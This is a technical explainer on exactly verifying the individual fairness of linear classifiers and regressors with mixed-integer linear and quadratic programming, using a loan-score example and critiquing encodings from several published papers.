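# Exact verification of linear classifiers and regressors with mixed-integer linear and quadratic programming

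## What does it mean to verify a linear model exactly?

A linear model computes a score g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b from features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), using fixed weights w and a fixed constant b. A linear regressor outputs the score itself, for example a predicted income. A linear classifier outputs yes if the score is zero or more and no if it is negative. Verifying such a model exactly means proving that it has a stated property on every valid input, or producing an actual counterexample if it does not. Most of the verification work on linear models concerns the fairness property that two people who are alike in the ways that matter should get the same decision, or nearly the same prediction. Exact verification searches for a pair that violates this property using an integer-programming solver, which is software for optimisation problems where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

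The running example is a small loan score that gives an applicant 1 point for belonging to group A, 6 for having a savings account, 10 for a steady job and 14 for owning a home. The lender approves the loan when the total reaches a threshold t. In the linear model, each feature is 0 or 1, the points are the weights, and b is −t, so a total of exactly t gives a score of zero and an approval. Membership of group A is a protected attribute, a feature such as sex or ethnicity that should not affect the decision. It affects the score, but whether it ever changes a decision depends on t and on the totals that the other three features can produce.

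Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier to data, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). The probability rises with the score, so "approve at a probability of one half or more" is the same rule as "approve at a score of zero or more", and a different cut-off only changes b. A proof about the linear classifier therefore also holds for the logistic model's decisions, but not for differences between its probabilities, because those are not linear in the features.

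### Where linear scores still make decisions

*Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls logistic regression "still the workhorse of retail credit risk" and attributes this to its transparency to regulators and ease of operation as well as its statistical properties. The chapter also says that every large bank runs such a scorecard somewhere, which may be too strong. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, where decision trees were the main AI method for credit scoring. But the supervisors picked those banks from among banks already using AI. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the newer models mostly run alongside older tools, and banks sometimes approve small retail loans without a human decision.

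It has been unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers linear models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between European Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidance on what the Act covers. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed out that insurers and lenders commonly use linear and logistic regression for underwriting and consumer credit, so an exclusion would free many systems from the Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) name both methods in a paragraph on systems outside the definition, but that paragraph concerns systems for improving mathematical optimisation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition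 guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act still covers regression used for anything else. In November 2025, Singh and colleagues still found the point unclear.

Public bodies publish linear scores that anyone can add up on paper. Pennsylvania has had one as a sentencing aid since July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment*. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a total below 5 points marks an offender as low risk and a total of 12 or more as high risk, and age and gender are two of the seven factors. Virginia uses a scoring form to decide which drug and property offenders are eligible for an alternative sentence, as the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* explains. For prisoners already serving a federal sentence, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male Risk Item Scoring* form adds 35 points to the general score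 of a man under 26 and none to that of a man over 60. A score with age bands like these is still linear if each band has its own 0/1 feature. Doctors use a similar score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, to assess stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. It adds one point for high blood pressure, two for an earlier stroke and one for being a woman.

### Testing, auditing and proving

A simple way to look for cases where a protected attribute changes a decision is to generate applicants, change the attribute and see whether the decision changes. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call the search for such failures auditing. An auditor looks for a "witness", such as a pair of inputs, that violates the criterion as strongly as possible, while verification aims to prove that no witness exists within a specified domain. They describe auditing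 tools as typically heuristic, and verifiers as relying on formal methods that can produce certificates but are limited in the size of problem they can handle.

Exact verification can prove that a model has no violations, whereas random testing can miss violations that exist. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) compared the two methods on individual fairness, where a violation is a pair of valid, similar inputs that the model treats differently. They trained two linear classifiers on German Credit, a set of loan records with 20 features, and for one of them they blanked out the protected attribute, a combination of sex and marital status. Themis, a random tester, found no violation in either model using 50,000 samples. Their verifier proved that the blanked-out model had no violations and found a violating pair in the other model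 in under four minutes.

A test that finds no violations still bounds how common they are. If more than about one in 17,000 cases were violations, 50,000 independent draws would have found at least one with 95 per cent probability. This bound holds only for the particular way the samples were drawn, and it cannot show that there are no violations.

In one run, an exact optimiser finds the worst pair, which is either a violation or evidence that there is none. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies such solvers to neural networks, where they likewise either certify the model or return a counterexample.

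Verifiers also differ in the scope of the queries they answer. A local query concerns changes to one given input, such as whether a particular applicant with a steady job but no savings and no home would get a different answer in the other group. A global query covers every valid pair of inputs, such as whether the group makes a difference for any applicant. Most verification research has addressed local queries, typically whether a slight change to one particular image can alter its label. John and colleagues stress that individual fairness requires a global query, and that methods for local queries do not carry over directly. A local query has n unknowns for n features because only the altered copy is unknown, while a global query has 2n because both inputs are unknown.

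### From "similar people" to a search problem

The fairness property itself comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from a distance d(x, y) that expresses how far two individuals differ for the task at hand, with small values for people who deserve similar treatment. Their classifier M is randomised: it assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. Fairness then means that for every two individuals x and y,

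D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Everything depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a distance is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

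The condition is poorly suited to deterministic classifiers. If D is the usual statistical distance, two people either get the same outcome, at distance 0, or opposite outcomes, at distance 1. The condition then forces equal outcomes whenever d(x, y) is below 1, so if chains of such short steps link every pair of people, everybody must get the same outcome. John and colleagues use a simpler condition with two cut-offs, which requires outputs to be within δ of each other whenever inputs are within ε. Chains can still cause the same problem under this condition. The problem disappears if similar people may differ only in protected attributes, because no chain can then link applicants with different jobs or incomes.

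Their scheme allows this, because it sets tolerances feature by feature. A tolerance of 0 forces the two inputs to agree on a feature, an infinite tolerance lets them differ freely, and anything in between permits a limited gap. In their experiments they gave protected attributes an infinite tolerance and everything else a tolerance of 0. The conditions on the pair are the similarity constraints. An input is valid if each feature lies in its permitted range [lᵢ, uᵢ] and is a whole number where it has to be. With f for the model's prediction, the search problem reads:

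minimise f(x) − f(x′)

subject to |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, with x and x′ both valid.

The model violates the property exactly when the minimum, D\*, is less than −δ. The difference needs no absolute value because the constraints are symmetric in x and x′. If a pair has a difference of +7, the swapped pair also satisfies the constraints and has a difference of −7. For a linear regressor, f is the score, so the objective is linear, and each constraint |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ splits into two linear ones, xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ εᵢ. A classifier is harder to encode because the sign of a score is not a linear function of the features.

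John and colleagues report a violating pair for a linear classifier of census incomes. Both records in the pair describe a married 60-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works eight hours a week in a professional job. The classifier predicts an income of 50,000 or more if his race is "White" and below 50,000 if it is "Other".

(Their method covers linear models and two kinds of kernel model, which draw curved boundaries. Vidal and Ferry file it under neural networks, but as *Fairify* (2022) points out, it does not apply to those.)

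A solver can sometimes answer the fairness question without finding D\* itself. Any pair with a difference below −δ is a violation, even if it is not the worst one, and any proved lower bound on D\* that is at least −δ rules violations out. If the proved bound is below −δ but the solver has found no violating pair, the question is still open. A verifier is sound if its answer "no violation" is always right. It is complete if it always finishes, with either a correct "no violation" or a real violating pair. Gradient descent, the usual tool for optimising models, may find a violating pair, but it proves no lower bound, so it cannot justify the answer "no violation".

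### How a solver proves a bound

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and requires some variables to be whole numbers. With a quadratic objective it becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), and with quadratic constraints a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP). The whole-number requirement makes a MILP hard. Without it, the problem is an ordinary linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Solvers therefore begin by dropping the requirement, which gives an easier problem called the relaxation. In the standard case, described in *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), a variable that had to be 0 or 1 may now take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation allows every solution the original problem allows, so its minimum is a lower bound on the original minimum.

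For example, a regressor has two whole-number features, each from 0 to 10, with weights 5 and 4. The amounts by which x′ exceeds x in the two features are u and v, and two inputs count as similar when 6|u| + 4|v| ≤ 24 and |u| + 2|v| ≤ 6. These constraints limit the two features jointly, instead of giving each its own tolerance, so that the problem is not trivial to solve. The difference to minimise is −5u − 4v. Negative values of u or v only raise it, so we can assume both are at least zero.

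The relaxation has its minimum at u = 3, v = 1.5, where the difference is −21. But v must be a whole number, so the solver branches. It makes one subproblem with v ≤ 1 and another with v ≥ 2, which together include every whole number, and solves the relaxation of each. If a subproblem's solution is still fractional and the subproblem might contain a better pair than the best found so far, the solver branches again.

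| Region | Best point of the relaxation | Lower bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | u = 3, v = 1.5 | −21 | branch on v |
| v ≥ 2 | u = 2, v = 2 | −18 | whole numbers, so a real pair; region closed |
| v ≤ 1 | u = 3⅓, v = 1 | −20⅔ | could beat −18; branch on u |
| v ≤ 1, u ≤ 3 | u = 3, v = 1 | −19 | real pair; region closed |
| v ≤ 1, u ≥ 4 | u = 4, v = 0 | −20 | real pair, and the minimum |

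This is branch and bound, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes as the basis of many commercial solvers. It saves much of the work by leaving some regions unsplit. *A Tutorial on Clique Problems in Communications and Signal Processing* (2018) explains that a solver can skip a branch when its lower bound is above a value already achieved elsewhere. Once the solver has found the pair with −20, it can skip a region with a lower bound of −18, whether or not the region's solution is fractional.

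Verification can often stop before the solver has found the minimum. With a tolerance δ of 21, the first row of the table proves that there is no violation. With δ = 20.8, the first row is not enough, but the next two are, since −18 and −20⅔ both lie above −20.8. With δ = 19, the pair in the last row is a violation.

None of this involves going through the inputs one at a time, and for a toy of this size the proof fits on two lines. On the side where v ≤ 1,

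5u + 4v = ⅚(6u + 4v) + ⅔v ≤ 20 + ⅔,

and on the side where v ≥ 2,

5u + 4v = 5(u + 2v) − 6v ≤ 30 − 12 = 18.

Each line is a sum of multiples of the constraints, so it holds for any u and v that satisfy those constraints. The model has 121 valid inputs and 14,641 ordered pairs, and the two lines cover every similar pair. A linear-programming solver finds such multipliers for each region as a by-product. If the solver's arithmetic is right, a completed search is therefore a proof about all valid similar pairs, including those that no data set contains.

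The same scheme works for an MIQP as long as the solver can bound each region from below. This is easy when the quadratic function is convex (bowl-shaped). Otherwise, the solver usually has to split the ranges of continuous variables as well.

Branch and bound is not guaranteed to be fast, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. To speed up the search, solvers add cutting planes (extra constraints that remove fractional points), simplify the problem beforehand, and use heuristics to find good solutions early. Vidal and Ferry cite experiments showing that better algorithms and hardware have together made solvers three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s.

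John and colleagues also use relaxation to reduce branching, by letting a feature such as age remain fractional throughout the search. A proof of "no violation" is still valid, because it covers a larger set of inputs that includes all the valid ones. But a counterexample pair may contain a value no valid input can have, and the verifier must then reject it and keep looking, possibly forever. This explains an apparent contradiction in their paper, where the abstract describes the verifiers for linear classifiers as "sound but not complete" and the body calls the linear case exact. If the solver enforces every whole-number requirement and runs to completion, which can take exponential time in the worst case, the search is both sound and complete.

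## How is the largest difference between two predictions computed?

For a linear regressor, the difference between two predictions is

g(x) − g(x′) = (w·x + b) − (w·x′ + b) = w·(x − x′).

The constant b cancels, because adding the same amount to everyone's prediction changes no difference. The search problem given earlier minimises this quantity, but by symmetry a verifier can just as well maximise it, which is easier to think about. The MILP is then:

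maximise w·(x − x′)

subject to

xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ and x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every feature i,

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ and lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i,

xᵢ and x′ᵢ whole numbers for every discrete feature i.

This problem has 2n variables and would be an ordinary linear program without its last line. The model has a violating pair exactly when the maximum, Δ, is greater than δ. John and colleagues, who proposed this formulation, point out that a verifier can shrink it by dropping one of the two variables for any feature with a tolerance of 0, and both inequalities for any feature with an infinite tolerance. All the models in their experiments are classifiers, so they report no running times for regressors. In many cases, a regressor can be verified without a solver.

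### When arithmetic is enough

Suppose that each feature has its own range and its own tolerance, and that there are no other conditions. The largest possible change in feature i, mᵢ, is then the smaller of the tolerance εᵢ and the width of the range, uᵢ − lᵢ. For a whole-number feature whose range starts and ends at whole numbers, mᵢ is that value rounded down. No feature can contribute more than |wᵢ|mᵢ to the difference. Since the features do not constrain each other, one pair can reach all of these limits at once, and so

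Δ = |w₁|m₁ + … + |wₙ|mₙ.

For example, a regressor predicts income in thousands. It adds 0.5 for each year of age and 1.2 for each weekly working hour, and subtracts 3 for each child. Two people count as similar if they are within 2.5 years, 4 hours and 1 child of each other. Ages are whole numbers, so the age gap is at most 2, and the largest difference is Δ = 0.5 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 8.8. A 42-year-old who works 40 hours and has one child differs by this amount from a 40-year-old who works 36 hours and has two. If the verifier allowed fractional ages, it would get 9.05. With a tolerance δ of 9, it would then report a violation with an age gap of 2.5 years, although the model has none.

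The ranges matter most where the tolerance is infinite, because nothing else then limits the change. In *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022) study a related problem, training a model against the worst plausible shift in its data. When they treated a feature that can only be −1 or 1 as an unbounded number, the worst case included a record in which that feature was 15,312.

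Categorical features need a small change to the formula. In a one-hot encoding, each level of the feature has its own 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables equals 1. If the level may change freely, the feature contributes its largest weight minus its smallest. A region feature with weights 3, −2 and 5 contributes 7. Treating the three 0/1 variables as unrelated features would give 10, from a pair in which one person lives in two regions and the other only in the third. (Some encodings leave out one level, which then has a weight of 0 that counts in the comparison.)

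These formulas are enough for the most common fairness check on a regressor, in which only the protected attribute may differ between the two inputs. Every other feature then cancels, and Δ is the difference between the attribute's largest and smallest weights. In the loan score, Δ is the 1 point for belonging to group A.

Another kind of similarity constraint allows at most k features to differ, by any amount. The verifier computes how much each feature could add to the difference between the two predictions, sorts these amounts and adds up the k largest. In the loan example the amounts are 1, 6, 10 and 14, so the predictions for two applicants who differ in at most two features can be up to 24 points apart.

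*It's All in the Mix* (Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2023) proves a local version of this for one-hot features. Its training method repeatedly needs the worst altered copy of a given record, with a fixed number of features changed. For each feature, the algorithm picks the best level other than the current one. It then sorts the features by how much each switch gains and makes the required number of switches, starting with the largest gain. If a record has 20 features with five levels each, almost 16 million other records differ from it in exactly five features, but the algorithm only has to compare 20 gains. The proof assumes that the score is linear, that the distance counts how many features change and ignores the size of each change, and that every combination of levels is a valid record.

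### Rules that link features

Real records often violate that last condition. Suppose two loan applicants may differ in savings and home ownership but agree on everything else. The formula gives a largest difference of 6 + 14 = 20. Now suppose the lender awards points for savings or for a home, but not both. If s and h are the 0/1 features for savings and home ownership, the rule is s + h ≤ 1, and the verifier must impose it on each applicant separately. Each applicant can then earn 0, 6 or 14 points from the two features, so the largest difference falls to 14.

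The formula still gives an upper bound, because a rule only removes pairs. If the tolerance δ is 20 or more, the verifier can ignore the rule. With δ = 15, the formula can't determine whether there is a violation, but the MILP with the rule proves that there is none.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, collect rules of this kind for consumer finance. They study the changes a person can make to their own record, and they separate conditions on single features from conditions that tie features together. A whole number of accounts, at most 10, is a condition on a single feature. By contrast, someone without a job must have zero working hours, which ties two features together. As a linear constraint this is

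hours ≤ 168 × employed,

where 168 is the number of hours in a week and "employed" is 0 or 1. (Their table prints the inequality with the two features swapped, which would let an unemployed person work 40 hours.) They also class one-hot encodings as linked, since the 0/1 variables depend on each other. But that link stays inside one categorical feature, so the largest-minus-smallest formula can deal with it.

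Another of their examples links the length of a customer's account history to age. Take a regressor that adds 3 for each year of history, from 0 to 40, and subtracts 1 for each year of age, from 18 to 80. If both can vary freely, the largest difference is 3 × 40 + (80 − 18) = 182, but the higher-scoring customer is an 18-year-old who has held an account for 40 years. If nobody can open an account before 18, the history is at most age minus 18. The highest valid score is then 62, for a 58-year-old with 40 years of history, and the lowest is −80, for an 80-year-old with none. The largest difference is therefore 142.

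Links between features can also require the verifier to keep features that had cancelled. Suppose savings earn points only for applicants with a steady job, and home ownership earns points only for applicants without a steady job. Two applicants with the same job status can then differ in points for savings or for home ownership, but not both, so the largest difference is again 14, not 20. The 10 points for the job still cancel, but the verifier needs the job variable to determine which of the other two features can contribute to the difference.

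A linear program can be enough even when features are linked. In the account example, the best point of the relaxation already has whole-number values. Branching becomes necessary when the links make that point fractional. Suppose the lender awards points for at most one of savings, job and home, and the verifier writes this as three rules, one for each pair of features. All three variables can equal one half without breaking a rule, which gives the relaxation a score of (6 + 10 + 14)/2 = 15, although the true maximum is 14. Writing the same condition as a single rule, s + j + h ≤ 1 with j for the job, gives 14 without branching. Two encodings that allow the same applicants can therefore require different amounts of work from the solver.

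### Weighted budgets

A limit on the number of changed features treats all changes alike. A more realistic measure might count a different job as a bigger dissimilarity than different savings. Suppose that a difference in savings adds 2 to the dissimilarity, a difference in job adds 3 and a difference in home ownership adds 4, and that two applicants in the same group count as similar if their total dissimilarity is at most 5. The verifier now has to choose the differences that are worth the most points while keeping the total dissimilarity within 5.

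| Differences between the applicants | Cost | Points |
|---|---|---|
| home | 4 | 14 |
| savings and job | 5 | 16 |
| savings and home | 6 | over budget |
| job and home | 7 | over budget |

Sorting by points or by points per unit of cost no longer works, because both put home ownership first. Choosing it leaves a budget of 1, which is too small for any other feature. The best choice is savings and job, for 16 points. The relaxation chooses home ownership and uses the remaining unit for a third of job, for 17⅓ points. This exceeds a tolerance δ of 17, so the solver has to branch before it can prove that there is no violation.

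This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, which is NP-hard in general. It would be easy if the features were continuous. The verifier would change the feature with the most points per unit of budget as far as its range allows, then move on to the next best, and stop when the budget ran out.

The problem is easier when all features have the same cost. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a classifier's answer whatever the other features are. This too looks like a knapsack problem, but every feature counts as one, so sorting solves it. Their example classifier guesses whether a listener is young or old from whether they like each of four radio stations. One listener has a score of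 2.56 in favour of "young". If all four answers took their worst values, the score would fall by 14.82, to −12.26. The two most influential answers account for 6.43 and 5.90 of that fall. Holding those two fixed guarantees "young", because the score stays at 0.07 or more. For the general problem, Marques-Silva and colleagues note that well-known algorithms exist whose running time depends on the size of the numbers involved. These algorithms are fast when the costs are small whole numbers.

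### A quadratic measure of similarity

Both tolerances and budgets measure each feature's change on its own. The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the changes combine. It counts two inputs as similar when

(x − x′)ᵀS(x − x′) ≤ ε²,

where S is a symmetric matrix. The entries on its diagonal determine how much each feature matters, and the others make it more or less costly for two features to change together. If S is the identity matrix, this is ordinary straight-line distance.

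Assume that S is positive definite, which means that every change other than zero has a positive distance. With d for the change x − x′, the task is to maximise w·d subject to dᵀSd ≤ ε². If the features are continuous and their ranges leave enough room, there is again a closed form. Since S is positive definite, it has a square root S^(1/2), and

w·d = (S^(−1/2)w)·(S^(1/2)d).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The first vector has length √(wᵀS⁻¹w). The second has length √(dᵀSd), which is at most ε. So

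Δ = ε√(wᵀS⁻¹w),

and the change d = εS⁻¹w/√(wᵀS⁻¹w) reaches it.

With w = (3, 4), S the identity and ε = 0.5, the answer is 0.5 × √(9 + 16) = 2.5, from the change (0.3, 0.4). If both features must be whole numbers, the smallest possible change has length 1, so no two different inputs are similar and the answer is 0. The gap between the two answers depends on ε in an irregular way:

| ε | Δ, continuous features | Δ, whole-number features | Best whole-number change |
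|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | (0, 1) |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 7 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | (0, 2) |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | (3, 4) |

There is no general formula for the whole-number column, so a solver has to search. The objective is linear but one constraint is quadratic, which makes the problem an MIQCP. Without the whole-number requirement, the allowed changes form an ellipsoid, or an ellipsoid cut off by the ranges, so the relaxation is convex. Standard methods can solve it to any desired accuracy, and branch and bound works as before. If the features are continuous and the formula fails only because of the ranges, solving that one convex problem is enough.

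### Replacing the ellipsoid with linear bounds

Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, wanted to keep the whole problem a MILP, since their encoding of a neural network already was one. They replace the ellipsoid with a box around it. The eigenvectors of S are the directions of the ellipsoid's axes. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of length 1 and λᵢ its eigenvalue, then

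dᵀSd = λ₁(u₁·d)² + … + λₙ(uₙ·d)².

No term is negative, so if the sum is at most ε², each term is too. This gives two linear inequalities per axis:

−ε/√λᵢ ≤ uᵢ·d ≤ ε/√λᵢ.

Every similar pair satisfies the box constraints, so a proof of "no violation" over the box also holds for the ellipsoid. But the corners of the box lie outside the ellipsoid, so the largest difference over the box is only an upper bound on Δ, and the pair that attains it may not be similar.

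For a linear regressor with continuous features, the box can overstate Δ substantially. With w = (3, 4), S the identity and ε = 0.5, a box along the coordinate axes gives 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5, while the true answer is 2.5. If the tolerance is 3, the model has no violation, but the box's bound is too large to prove this. The identity matrix has many possible sets of eigenvectors, so the box could instead have one axis along w, which gives exactly 2.5. If S has ones on the diagonal and one half elsewhere, the eigenvectors are fixed, and the box gives 2.52 against a true 2.08. With n features, the box can overstate Δ by a factor of up to √n, or ten for 100 features. A linear regressor can avoid this error by using the exact formula or the MIQCP.

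The paper contains two errors that matter to anyone implementing it. The derivation gives ε/√λᵢ, but the final program is printed with ε²/√λᵢ. The experiments use ε from 0.01 to 0.25, and at 0.25 the printed bounds would be four times too narrow. They would then exclude pairs that are similar, so a "no violation" answer could be wrong. The proof in the extended version also states the key implication backwards, claiming that every pair in the box is similar.

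The matrix S in the experiments is not positive definite. It is built from a model trained to predict the sensitive attribute, such as race, from the other features, and it gives zero distance to changes along the directions that this model uses. Two people who differ only along those directions count as identical, even if their recorded features are far apart. S therefore has no inverse, so the formula ε√(wᵀS⁻¹w) does not apply. If the regressor's weights have any component along a zero-distance direction, only the ranges limit the difference. If they have none, Δ is ε times the length of w, as long as the ranges allow a difference that large. All the non-zero eigenvalues of this S equal 1, so if there are at least two, the choice of eigenvectors is again arbitrary, and the box bound can depend on which ones the software returns.

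Benussi and colleagues applied the method to networks trained without the sensitive attributes. At ε = 0.25, their bound on the difference in predicted probability exceeded 0.5 for every network, and they conclude that similar people could be assigned to different classes. This does not follow for the Mahalanobis distance, because an upper bound above 0.5 does not show that any similar pair differs by that much. The conclusion is better supported for their other main similarity measure, a tolerance for each feature, which is already linear and so needs no box. However, the solver's 180-second limit may also have left some bounds loose.

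A bound on the score difference also limits how far apart two of a logistic model's probabilities can be. The curve that turns scores into probabilities is steepest at a score of zero. A score difference of Δ therefore has the most effect when the two scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2, and the probabilities then differ by

2/(1 + e^(−Δ/2)) − 1.

For Δ = 2.5 this is about 0.55. A pair of similar inputs can come close to that figure only if their scores are on either side of zero. Whether the model has such a pair depends on the constant b, which had no effect on the score difference.

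## How is a change of class encoded?

A linear classifier gives two inputs different classes when one score is zero or more and the other is negative. The gap between the scores does not determine whether this happens. In the loan example, membership of group A adds only 1 point, but this changes the decision if an applicant's other features add up to exactly one point less than the threshold. So the constant b matters again, and the verifier must encode the condition that the scores are on opposite sides of zero in a form that a solver can handle.

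John and colleagues multiply the two scores. Two numbers with the same sign have a positive product and two numbers with opposite signs have a negative one, so they treat two inputs as having the same class exactly when

g(x)·g(x′) ≥ 0.

Their verifier minimises this product over all valid, similar pairs and reports a violation if the minimum is negative. The product of two linear functions is quadratic, so the problem is an MIQP. They conclude that MIQP solvers give a sound and complete verifier. However, the objective is not convex, although they say it is, and the test misses violations in which one score is exactly zero.

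### Why the product is not convex

Multiplied out, the product is

g(x)·g(x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + b(w·x + w·x′) + b².

Only the first term is quadratic, so only that term affects convexity. If z is the vector of length 2n that lists the features of x and then those of x′, the term equals zᵀQz, where Q consists of four n × n blocks:

| | x | x′ |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | ½wwᵀ |
| x′ | ½wwᵀ | 0 |

Here wwᵀ is the matrix of all products wᵢwⱼ. The diagonal blocks are zero because the term never multiplies two features of the same input. The other blocks contain a factor of one half because each product xᵢx′ⱼ appears twice in zᵀQz.

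A quadratic function is convex when its matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀQz is never negative. Q is not positive semidefinite, although John and colleagues say it is. It has the eigenvalues ½‖w‖² and −½‖w‖², with eigenvectors (w, w) and (w, −w), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. All its other eigenvalues are zero. With a single feature, w = 1 and b = 0, the product is xx′, which equals −1 at x = 1 and x′ = −1. The block wwᵀ is positive semidefinite on its own, which may explain the mistake.

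The same thing is visible without matrices:

g(x)·g(x′) = ¼(g(x) + g(x′))² − ¼(g(x) − g(x′))².

The first square curves upwards, but the second has a minus sign, so the product curves downwards as the two scores move apart. Only features that may differ between the inputs contribute to the second square. If the verifier uses a single variable for each feature on which the inputs must agree, the negative eigenvalue rises to minus half the sum of the squared weights of the remaining features, which is zero only if all those weights are zero. In the loan example, it rises from −166.5 to −0.5 when only the group may differ.

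Methods for convex problems rely on the fact that a point with zero slope is a global minimum. Suppose that g(x) = x, where x ranges from −3 to 3, and that two inputs are similar if they are at most 1 apart. A descent method that starts at x = x′ = 2 lowers both inputs equally until it reaches x = x′ = 0, where the slope is zero and the product g(x)g(x′) is 0. If the product were a convex function, this would prove that there is no violation. But the similar inputs x = 0.5 and x′ = −0.5 have different classes and give a product of −0.25. Konno and Kuno (1992), in *Linear multiplicative programming*, describe the product of two linear functions as a typical non-convex function that can have several local minima. Branch and bound needs a valid lower bound for every region, and a local minimum does not provide one. A solver that wrongly assumes convexity can therefore discard a region that contains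 a violation.

The published experiments may be unaffected. John and colleagues also let the user choose discrete features to fix in both inputs, with one solver run for each combination of values. In their experiments, only protected attributes could differ. If the verifier fixes those, the two scores become s + c and s + c′, where s is the part both inputs share and c and c′ are constants. The product (s + c)(s + c′) is an upward parabola in s, so each of these smaller problems is convex. The claim fails when ordinary features may differ as well, for example when two people count as similar if their ages are within a few years, unless the verifier fixes those features too.

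### Violations at a score of zero

The product test also fails when one score is zero and the other is negative. A score of zero counts as positive, so scores of 0 and −1 give different decisions, but their product is 0.

Suppose the loan threshold t is 15 and similar applicants may differ only in their group. A home owner without savings or a job has 14 points outside group A, and the lender refuses the loan. The same person in group A has 15 points and gets the loan. The scores are −1 and 0, so their product is 0. No similar pair has a negative product, because that would require one score of at least 1 and the other of at most −1, and the group changes the score by only one point. The minimum is therefore 0, and the test reports no violation.

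The other three features can add up to 0, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20, 24 or 30 points. The group changes someone's decision whenever the threshold is one point above one of these totals, and the product test misses the violation at all eight of those thresholds.

Counting a product of zero as a violation would cause the opposite error. With t = 14, the home owner scores 0 outside group A and 1 inside it, and gets the loan either way. No decision depends on the group, because no combination of the other features adds up to 13. Yet the minimum of the product is 0, just as it is with t = 15, which does produce a violation.

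Lowering the threshold by half a point fixes the problem. All totals are whole numbers, so "at least 15" and "at least 14.5" describe the same applicants, and no score can now be zero. The home owner's scores become −0.5 and 0.5, so their product is −0.25 and the test finds the violation. With a threshold of 13.5 instead of 14, the minimum product is 0.25, and the test correctly reports no violation. Adding ½ to b works for any classifier whose scores are all whole numbers.

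Scores that people add up on paper often land exactly on a threshold. A model whose weights are fitted by computer to many decimal places rarely produces a score of exactly zero, but the product of two small scores can be so close to zero that a solver treats it as zero. For example, scores of 0.001 and −0.001 have a product of −0.000001, which can fall within the solver's numerical tolerance.

### How solvers minimise the product

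John and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial solver. According to GAMS's guide *CPLEX*, the solver rejects non-convex quadratic objectives by default, because such a problem can take many orders of magnitude longer to solve than a convex one of similar size. The user can change a setting to allow them, but one of the options returns only a locally best point, so its result can't prove a claim about all pairs.

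The algorithms require the matrix to be positive semidefinite everywhere, even if the product is non-negative for every valid pair, because they compute a factorisation that exists only for such matrices. Ed Klotz, an optimisation specialist, explained this in a reply that BoJensen (2018) posted in the forum thread *Q in 'objective' is not positive semi-definite*.

If every variable in the quadratic term is 0 or 1, a solver can make the objective convex without changing the problem. CPLEX adjusts the matrix this way by default, according to AIMMS's *Adjust MIQP*. One method is to add a multiple of x² − x for each variable. This term is zero when x is 0 or 1, so the objective stays the same at valid inputs, but every eigenvalue rises. A multiple of ½‖w‖² raises the lowest eigenvalue to zero, which makes the objective convex. However, the relaxation gets weaker, because x² − x is −¼ when x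 is ½. In the loan example, with eight variables for the two applicants, this can put the adjusted objective as much as 8 × ¼ × 166.5 = 333 below the true product.

Other solvers handle non-convex objectives directly. Gurobi has accepted them since version 9.0 and has needed no special setting since version 11.0, though its makers still advise a convex formulation where one is available. Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP first check whether a problem is convex and, if not, typically bound it with McCormick inequalities, as *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation* (2025) explains. To apply these to the scores y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′), the solver replaces their product with a new variable p. If both scores lie between L and U, then (y − L)(y′ − L) and (U − y)(U − y′) cannot be negative. Multiplying these out gives

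p ≥ L(y + y′) − L² and p ≥ U(y + y′) − U².

(Two similar inequalities bound p from above, but minimisation does not need them.)

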